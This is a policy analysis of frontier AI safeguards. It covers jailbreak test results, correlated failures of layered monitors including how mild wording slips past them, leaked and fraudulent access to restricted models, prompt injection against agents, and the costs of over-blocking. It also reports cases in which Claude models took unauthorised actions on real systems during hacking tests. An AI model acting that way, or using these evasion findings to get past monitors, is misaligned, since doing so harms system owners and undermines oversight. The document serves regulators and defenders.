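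Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon on its own initiative. When Google released the model around the end of September, only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. The day before the announcement, Google's chief executive and other technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police the risks of their own systems. That may have encouraged caution, but there is no public evidence that officials asked for this restriction.

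Google had trained Argon to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but evidently didn't see those refusals as a reason to release the model to everyone at once. Access went through its Fairwind Program, which Google describes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* as open to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026), but Google gave no date for general release. Under Google's framework, the scope of a deployment counts in assessing the remaining risk, so the narrow release may have helped Argon pass. But the framework doesn't require companies to start with a vetted group.

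Anthropic's own decisions about Mythos are harder to separate from the government's. Anthropic itself first restricted the model in April, until it had sufficient safeguards for a wider release. The model's skill at writing exploits gave it reason for caution. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that, in tests, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. Later that month, the government took over the list of permitted users.

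By November, Anthropic again controlled most access to Mythos 5.2, the restricted counterpart of the public Fable 5.2. It had separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, though the government still had a say in who was admitted to the highest cyber tier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* can't have required the cyber restriction, since it has no threshold for hacking. In biology, the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining classifier exemptions for trusted users, which resembles the split between Fable and Mythos, but it doesn't require a separate product.

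Therefore, none of the three restrictions followed automatically from a written threshold. The companies and the government both limited access when they were worried, which suggests that they didn't fully trust refusals for the strongest hacking capabilities. But a company is free to lift a limit it imposed voluntarily, and its competitors have no duty to copy it.

### How a voluntary text becomes law

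California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework may now be fined. Previously, nobody outside the company could enforce these promises. Anthropic said it endorsed the bill partly because developers would have to keep their commitments or face monetary penalties.

The state's ability to enforce the promise then depends heavily on its wording. If a framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and the company's own tests show that it answers 1 in 10, the state's attorney general has a straightforward case. If the framework instead calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, the attorney general must show that the argument was too weak to count, against a company that employs many of the world's experts on the subject. The law therefore rewards vague writing,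 and makes xAI's cruder standard easier to enforce than Anthropic's better one.

Companies have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic similarly keeps its compliance framework apart from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Separating them makes sense because a legal document has to cover what the law lists, whatever the company's priorities. But it also lets a company put its minimum duties in the enforceable document and its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one. California's ban on materially false statements about risk gives officials some power over both.

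A company can also change its framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and the fourth revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. California allows a developer to amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Officials can therefore hold a company to its current framework but can't easily stop the company from weakening it.

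GovAI points out that the companies' voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic said that California's SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did. A law based on these frameworks makes it harder for a company to abandon its safeguards quietly, and it requires large developers that had no framework to write one.

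## How well refusals and filters hold under attack

A developer that releases a dangerous model with refusals and classifiers as safeguards is relying on them being hard to bypass. UK government testers have bypassed every set of safeguards they have examined, but the time it took ranged from minutes to days. A safeguard that withstands experts for days may be adequate for some capabilities but not others.

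### What expert testers achieve

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a developer's policy forbids. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. Once jailbroken, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

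The best-defended models became much harder to break. In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Another leading model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute credits this roughly fortyfold increase to extra layers of defense several companies had added, such as real-time monitoring. But the comparison covers only two models and one subject, which companies defend more heavily than almost any other. In other subjects, the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

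The time needed to break the latest models also varies by provider, from about 30 minutes for some to about five hours for others, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies. Smarter models don't resist attacks better by default. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A regulator therefore can't infer much from a developer's reputation or a model's generation, and needs separate results for each model and each subject.

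Government testers can have advantages that criminals lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave American and British officials versions of its models with no safeguards, internal documents about its classifiers, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The officials found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards because a simple patch would not have fixed the underlying weakness. An outsider without this help would probably need much longer, unless someone had already published a working jailbreak. The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard may also become a less useful measure of its strength, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended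 systems.

The institute also tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that within a few hours the testers had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, they had extended it to tasks where the model uses tools over several steps, but did not get the model to complete a long attack. The institute called these interim results from a short test and warned that the times did not measure how robust Fable was compared with other models.

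At the end of June, Anthropic still said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Both accounts can be true if a universal jailbreak has to do more than get the model to answer single questions and carry out parts of an attack. A regulator that used the word "universal" in a rule would have to define it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, has the most detailed results for a recent product. Anthropic hired outside companies to attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for published flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions the testers got an exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable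 results unaided, though it does not report testing this.

Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask for information on 200 subjects, half harmful and half dual-use, and got useful answers on two, both dual-use. These are good results, but 74 hours is little compared with the time a hostile government could spend, and the developer chose the testers and published the findings itself.

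0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* supports the same conclusion. 0DIN, which sells a tool for finding such weaknesses, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because the June shutdown cut testing short. The counts are based on a catalogue of known attacks, so they don't measure how well a model would resist a new one.

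Most of this progress comes from the classifiers. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 without them, on plainly worded harmful requests in seven languages. The model failed to give a harmless response to 5.3% of them, up from 3.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were answers about illegal drugs that discouraged use but included practical detail. In Anthropic's own chat product, which adds written safety instructions to every conversation, Fable 5.1's failure rate was about 0.5%. A business that builds on the model without those instructions gets weaker refusals. An official who approved one version's refusals would therefore need new results for the next version, and for each way the developer sells it.

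### What retries and extra layers do to the odds

An attacker who fails to get past a filter can try again. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A filter that stops 99.9% of attacks reduces this chance to about 10%, but making 1,000 attempts raises it to about 63% again.

Limiting the number of attempts can help as much as improving the filter. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the company suspends any account after five blocked requests. An attacker with one account then has about a 5% chance of getting an answer before the suspension (1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049). With 20 accounts, the chance rises to 63%. The filter's value therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open another account, which a company can control with identity checks but not with a classifier.

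In practice, attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works every time can reuse it and share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

Developers reply that attackers must get past several safeguards at once. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, an attack gets past both 0.25% of the time, because 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the figure is 5% and the second layer adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that covers the cases in between:

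P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With two layers that each miss 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that pass both layers | Chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
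| 0 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 1 | 5% | 99% |

Even a weak correlation makes the pair almost five times as leaky as two unrelated layers.

### Whether real layers fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and gave an automated attacker 100 harmful tasks. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. A classifier that checks requests and responses reduced this to 3%, another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. When the researchers ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard, four of the seven hardly ever changed the model's response. A company could truthfully have advertised seven safeguards, although the classifier provided nearly all the protection. A different kind of automated attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past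 even the classifier 19% of the time.

The researchers then removed the strong classifier and attacked the other six safeguards as one system. Tests of each safeguard on its own had suggested that 47% of attacks would succeed, but 57% did. The best of the six, used alone, let 65% of attacks succeed, so combining them produced less than half of the improvement a developer would have expected. Separate tests overstated the combined protection in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

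The layers' failures were clearly correlated, but the experiment could not establish why. When the researchers attacked the model twice without safeguards, the two runs succeeded on many of the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Much of the overlap came from the tasks themselves, since some harmful requests are easier to get answered regardless of the safeguards. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that layers built differently will fail on different requests.

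Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on how plainly the request states its aim. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions each, which differed only in how plainly they stated the aim. Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests in the bluntest version and 340 in the mildest. For 344 requests, it refused the bluntest version but answered at least one milder version, and graders judged at least one answer harmful for 86% of these requests.

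Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests. Of the 344 requests, the best monitor missed 153 and the worst missed 321. The monitors and the model both treated blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tended to make mistakes on the same requests, even without a skilled attacker.

Monitors are usually scored by how many harmful requests they catch, which can overstate how much protection they add to a model's own refusals. Llama Guard 3, a widely used monitor, flagged 94% of the bluntest requests, but the model would have refused nearly all of those anyway. It flagged only 4% of the mildly worded requests that the model answered. A regulator should ask for a monitor's catch rate on the harmful requests that the model answers.

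Adding monitors barely helped. Each monitor adds false alarms, so keeping the combined false-alarm rate at 1% means making each one less strict. Under that limit, no pair set to block any request that either monitor flagged did better than the best single monitor. All seven together missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than the best one did alone.

Retraining worked better. After Karne trained one monitor on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, it caught 89% of the mildly worded harmful requests that the model answered, up from 24%. But it also wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless requests containing violent words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, up from 0.4%. Further training roughly halved those errors.

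Neither experiment shows how often a commercial product fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed used old, small models, and Karne used single requests in English. Anthropic's classifiers, trained for particular subjects and tested against determined attackers, may well overlap less. But both papers give a regulator good reason to test the product with every layer switched on, rather than multiply the results of separate tests.

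### Models that anyone can download

Refusals give very little assurance once a developer publishes a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A high refusal rate for an open-weight model describes only the unaltered version. Those refusals offer some protection against casual misuse, but they won't stop anyone willing to alter the model.

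Capability removal offers more durable protection. If the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, a user who strips away the refusals should be left with a less dangerous model. The institute has seen early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but considers it unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice.

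Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can also weaken a model too little to matter. Suppose a company's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new one would score 90%. If the company filters out material on cyberattacks and the new model scores 80% instead, the filtering has removed only a sixth of the improvement. An attacker would hardly notice the difference, especially if they could retry.

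Hacking ability is hard to remove from a model because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which developers want to keep. Removal may work better when the danger comes from a narrow body of facts, such as details about a particular pathogen. Even then, someone who has the missing material could train the model on it. A regulator that accepts capability removal should therefore ask what the model can do after skilled people have tried to restore the ability.

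### What blocking costs honest users

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to use them. Anthropic intends some of the blocking and expects it to affect legitimate work such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to make it, so the false-positive rate could fall to zero while penetration testers still could not use the model for their jobs. To judge how a safeguard affects legitimate users, a regulator would need to know how much of their work it blocks, broken down by profession.

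Published over-refusal rates can also mislead by leaving out requests that classifiers block. In Anthropic's main test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none through the company's API and 0.34% in the chat product. But Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers used in the finished product. On tests of hacking skill, those classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests. The public therefore gets little benefit from the newer model in cybersecurity, whether for attack or defence.

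The problem is worse because malicious requests are rare. If a service received ten million requests a day, 1,000 of them malicious, a filter that caught 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocked 1% of the others would block 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Blocking that many might be reasonable to prevent an epidemic, but it would be hard to justify to prevent spam.

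Extra layers can also block more than separate tests predict. Based on how each behaved alone, the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested should together have refused 60% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but the combined system refused 83%. On a second set, it refused 398 of 400. Few companies would sell a product that strict, but a rule that rewarded developers for adding layers would push them in that direction.

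### Grok's image filters

In January 2026 the safeguards on Grok, xAI's model, failed without a jailbreak. Users were turning ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images and posting them on X, the social network xAI owns. X first limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. It also said it would block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal.

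Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other. Reuters reported in February that Grok had produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. In many cases, the reporters had told it that the person pictured did not consent. The decline from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing the images, but the separate chatbot had not, so X's announcement was only partly true.

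Regulators acted without waiting for xAI to repair its filters. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. California's attorney general followed on January 14 and the European Commission on January 26. Limiting the tools to subscribers restricted access only by whether users had paid, and paying customers can abuse a photograph as easily as anyone else.

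The Reuters test was small and simple, but it showed whether the product would still do what the company had announced it would not do. An agency could run the same test in an afternoon on every publicly available version of the product.

### From a successful jailbreak to real harm

Grok's output did the damage directly, but in weapons and hacking a jailbreak is only one step towards harm, and tests of safeguards usually stop at that step. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its jailbreak results measure how often a model complies, not whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

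Other evidence suggests that the answers can be useful. In one of the institute's studies, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure for recovering viruses. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan of those who had only the internet. If, for example, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing a feasible plan is much less than making a weapon, but it is a real gain in ability, and safeguards that kept novices from getting such help would be worth having even if experts could break them in a day.

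The harm from a jailbreak also depends on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have given attackers something they had no other way to get. The same jailbreak today would rate zero on Anthropic's severity scale, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same logic, a safeguard on a closed model loses much of its value once an unguarded model can do the same thing. In late 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they give defenders that time to prepare.

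The hardest thing to measure is how many people refusals deter. A tester can count the hours needed to break a safeguard, but not the people who gave up after the first refusal or who switched to another model and succeeded. Developers could learn something about both groups from their records of blocked requests and banned accounts. To judge whether a safeguard that takes seven hours to break is adequate, a regulator would need to see those records and the test results.

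## How well access restrictions hold, and what they cost

Experts can get past most refusals and filters in hours or days, so a regulator might prefer to rely on a list of approved users. But outsiders get past those lists too, and the lists can be slow, intrusive and unfair to honest users.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic planned to give Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of its restricted model, to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders in a private chat group had used the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group was not using Mythos for attacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg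 published.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed* dates the first access to April 7 and Bloomberg's report to April 21, and says members of the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The demonstration makes it likely that the access was real, but the public has little more than the group's word that its members did no harm.

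David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with 40 people (1 − 0.999^40) and about 95% with 3,000. A list of 40 organisations therefore restricts access much less than a list of 40 people would.

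A more serious claim, that a China-linked group accessed Mythos, has weaker support. Albergotti reported on June 13, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), that the government suspected this had happened. The article relied on one unnamed person and could not establish which organisation was involved or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the export order. Fortune (2026) instead described the suspicion as use of the jailbreak that Amazon had found, which would be a failure of the filters rather than the access list. The think tank CEPA later cited China's reported access to Mythos as an example of how restrictions can be circumvented, but one anonymous source is not enough to support that.

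### Fraudulent accounts and resellers

The evidence of fraudulent accounts is much better. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Yet Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted the answers for *distillation*, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. In one case, a reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

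On June 10 Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a later, larger campaign, in which it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' report on the letter, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. In September, Anthropic accused Chinese labs of passing their customers' questions to Claude and presenting its answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

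The totals are huge, but the Alibaba campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, roughly what a busy programmer might send, so someone reviewing a single account might have seen nothing odd. Anthropic says it recognised the February campaigns by patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and highly repetitive requests. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

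All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and argues that the campaigns justify export controls on chips. Its count of fraudulent accounts is probably about right, since it can read its own records. Outsiders can't check which company was behind each account. Just Security reports some corroboration from OpenAI, another competitor, which told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions too.

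Most people who evade the restrictions are probably not building a rival model. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large, fairly open reseller market that serves students, professors and programmers in China, often at about a tenth of the official price. Some resellers may open accounts with stolen payment cards, though Qian could not determine how many. When a developer bans an account, suppliers can replace it within hours.

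People who buy AI access through resellers can't be sure which model they are getting. German researchers audited 17 resellers and found that a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real one. A criminal who buys access this way may get a much weaker model, but regulators shouldn't count on this accidental safeguard.

The checks that failed in these cases covered location, phone numbers and payment cards. Programmes for vetted users require much more, so the figures are a poor guide to how often impostors get into them. The figures do show how much effort a determined organisation will make to get an account.

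### What an identity check can establish

A passport and a live selfie can show that a real person whose face matches the document was present at the check, but not who uses the account the next day, who is paying that user, or what they intend to do. A check on a company can reveal even less. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's verification for business customers focused on the organisation rather than the individual user.

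Someone can also hire a real person to pass the check. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries for this, and an earlier trade in which iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 each. If verified identities for an AI service cost about $30 each, 24,000 would cost about $720,000. That would ruin many resellers' margins but would hardly deter a large AI company. An attacker who needs one account would pay only about $30. Identity checks are therefore better at making mass copying expensive than at stopping one well-prepared person, though someone who signs up under their own name leaves investigators a lead.

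The upper tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program require more than proof of identity. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show public credit for finding a flaw instead of an accreditation, and an in-house team must show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A record of honest work takes years to build and is some evidence of good intentions, but a firm with such a record can still employ a dishonest tester.

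The programme also has rules meant to keep approved users from losing control of their accounts. Red Team applicants must attest that they use company-controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. Anthropic's published terms require only the applicant's attestation for background checks, so a regulator would want to see the underlying records.

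OpenAI has concentrated on preventing stolen logins. Since September 1, individual members of its trusted-access programme have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes accounts much harder to steal but does little to stop members from willingly lending theirs, which OpenAI forbids by contract.

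The Ukrainian version of OpenAI's application form, *Подати запит на довірений доступ для кібербезпеки*, states that the checks on applicants are not meant to prevent every possible misuse. OpenAI therefore also blocks vetted users from malicious activity such as stealing credentials or deploying malware. An impostor who passes the identity check is still subject to a filter, though a looser one than the public's.

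Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to attempted biological misuse. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models. One would expect this if the restrictions worked, but it doesn't show which safeguard was responsible, because Anthropic kept Mythos behind an access list and let anyone use Fable behind filters. The report also covers only a selection of the misuse Anthropic detected, and Fable was public for barely two months of the period.

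### What honest users pay

The most obvious drawback of access restrictions is delay. Anthropic aims to decide within two days on Defense Access, its lowest tier, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access, for people who test systems such as power grids, has no target. An approved customer who gets Mythos through a cloud provider waits about five more business days.

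A two-day wait for approval may be tolerable for planned work, but it is long for a company facing an attacker who can turn a published flaw into a working exploit in an hour. Some applicants wait much less. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon.

Some defenders don't apply for access. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how Claude found and fixed one security problem in an Estonian engineer's own product before its safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the wait, the demand for a passport and the loss of any exemption from data storage, and used open-weight models instead. One of them, GLM 5.3, confirmed the problem, helped fix it and checked the fix. This is a single angry account, but it illustrates a general difficulty. The restriction took some of a defender's time and lost Anthropic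 a customer, and a criminal could have used the same open-weight models without anyone's permission.

The engineer's complaint about data storage was slightly overstated. Anthropic requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Other customers' stored conversations may describe unfixed flaws, which makes them valuable to a thief. The identity documents are also sensitive, and identity checks are spreading beyond security professionals. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to ask some Claude users for government identification.

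Small firms have a harder time getting access than large ones. A freelance penetration tester can't get the Anthropic tier designed for penetration testing, because only organisations may apply for it. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or credited discovery needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Even after approval, it needs separate permission to use Claude for clients, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves.

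Under OpenAI's terms, if someone breaks the rules using a customer's approved login, the customer must cover whatever OpenAI then owes to third parties, with no cap. This gives customers a strong reason to guard their logins, but a bank can absorb the risk much more easily than a two-person consultancy.

Some applicants never learn why they failed. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI's programme had rejected them even though they had passed the outside identity check. An OpenAI support agent replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals" and that staff could not give reasons. The researcher suspected a software fault, and a teammate had got in after several tries. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly. A year earlier, a customer made a similar complaint about OpenAI's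 general identity check in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*. Forum complaints can't show how often this happens, since people whose applications go smoothly rarely write about it, and the people running a programme without appeals have no good way to find out either.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is better, though the same company still judges the new application.

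### Power over the list

Whoever keeps the list can also remove people from it. Under its terms, OpenAI can suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Anthropic reserves similar discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Governments can use this power indirectly. In early June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. The White House soon asked Anthropic to remove the carrier over alleged links to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relays a report in Wired. The White House issued no formal order that SK Telecom could have challenged.

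The public evidence against SK Telecom is thin. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024, employed seven people there, and denies having any ties to the country. The concern was apparently about its parent, SK Group, which has large Chinese investments. But SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had received access in the same expansion. Officials may have had secret information that explains the difference, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was sound.

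Foreign defenders have reason to worry about depending on such a list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed at the G7 summit in June that "trusted partners" get privileged access to the latest models, and CEPA warns that Washington could withdraw that access at will. OpenAI was also restricting access for higher-risk organisations and countries in July, according to *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026). An honest security team in an affected country may still have to rely on weaker tools.

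RUSI also warns that governments could capture the companies. A place among the US government's trusted partners can be worth a lot of money, and without a common standard each developer has to negotiate alone. That will make it hard for a company to refuse when an official asks it to drop a customer. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where a published law at least sets out the AI Office's powers to demand access to models. A regulator that requires vetted access could reduce the risk by publishing the criteria, requiring written reasons and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone other than the developer.

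### Limits on what an agent can reach

Vetting users does not prevent an honest user's agent from causing harm. Agents often read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages and incoming emails. In an attack called *prompt injection*, a stranger can plant instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

Conventional software can usually keep commands apart from the data they act on. A language model receives both as one stream of text, and training can only make it less likely to follow commands contained in the data. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may therefore never fully eliminate the problem. It advises them to assume that an agent will sometimes follow such commands, and to limit the damage with controls that don't depend on the model.

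If an assistant that sorts a company's email can also read the customer database and write to any address, one hostile message might get it to send the database to a thief. Limiting the assistant to moving messages between folders wouldn't make it any harder to trick, but the same attack might then only misfile an invoice.

Access restrictions leave much unprotected. An agent allowed to edit files can ruin them, and one allowed only to write summaries can still mislead the people who read them. Useful work often requires a dangerous combination of permissions. An assistant that answers customers, for example, has to both read their records and send them messages. Limits set by a developer's customer also don't protect anyone from that customer. A developer with a duty to prevent misuse can't meet it by pointing out that a careful user would have run the agent in a closed network.

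The limits can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet.

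Anthropic reported three of the cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 records of tests. In August, staff found a batch of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A breach of a supposedly closed environment therefore went unrecognised for about seven months, even though Anthropic had unusually good means of looking for it. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment before each test would probably have revealed the fault in minutes.

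Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as the company's operational security. It mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A network rule can't prevent that if the task requires the internet, so safety then depends on the agent's judgement and on whoever is watching. In all these tests, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

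### How the failures compare

The table sets refusals and classifiers beside the two kinds of access restriction that regulators are most likely to meet.

| | Refusals and classifiers | Vetted access | Limits on an agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | Someone finds a prompt that works | An insider, impostor or stolen login lets the wrong person in | A wrong setting opens a route, or the agent does harm with permissions it needs |
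| Who is likely to notice | Hired testers, or the developer's monitoring | The account holder, the developer or a journalist | The owner of the damaged system, or someone searching old records |
| Time to repair once known | Days, and longer if the weakness is fundamental | Minutes to close an account | Minutes to correct a setting |
| What a regulator can inspect | Results of attacks, repeated for each new version | Approval files, login records and conversations, if the developer keeps them | Settings, and an attempt to get out |

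Failures of refusals and failures of vetting differ most in how far they spread. Every user of a model can use a published jailbreak until the developer responds. A leaked login can also be shared, but the developer can shut it off for everyone at once, and heavy use of one account is easy to spot. This is an advantage of vetting, except where a single answer is enough to do serious harm.

Developers can fix a failure in access restrictions quickly, but they don't always notice it quickly. Anthropic could presumably have removed the chat group from Mythos within minutes of identifying its access, yet the group had used the model for two weeks before the press reported it. Classifiers produce a signal each time they block something, so an attacker who fails repeatedly leaves many warnings. An approved user who turns to crime may set off very few, because the developer has configured the system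 to treat exploits from that account as normal.

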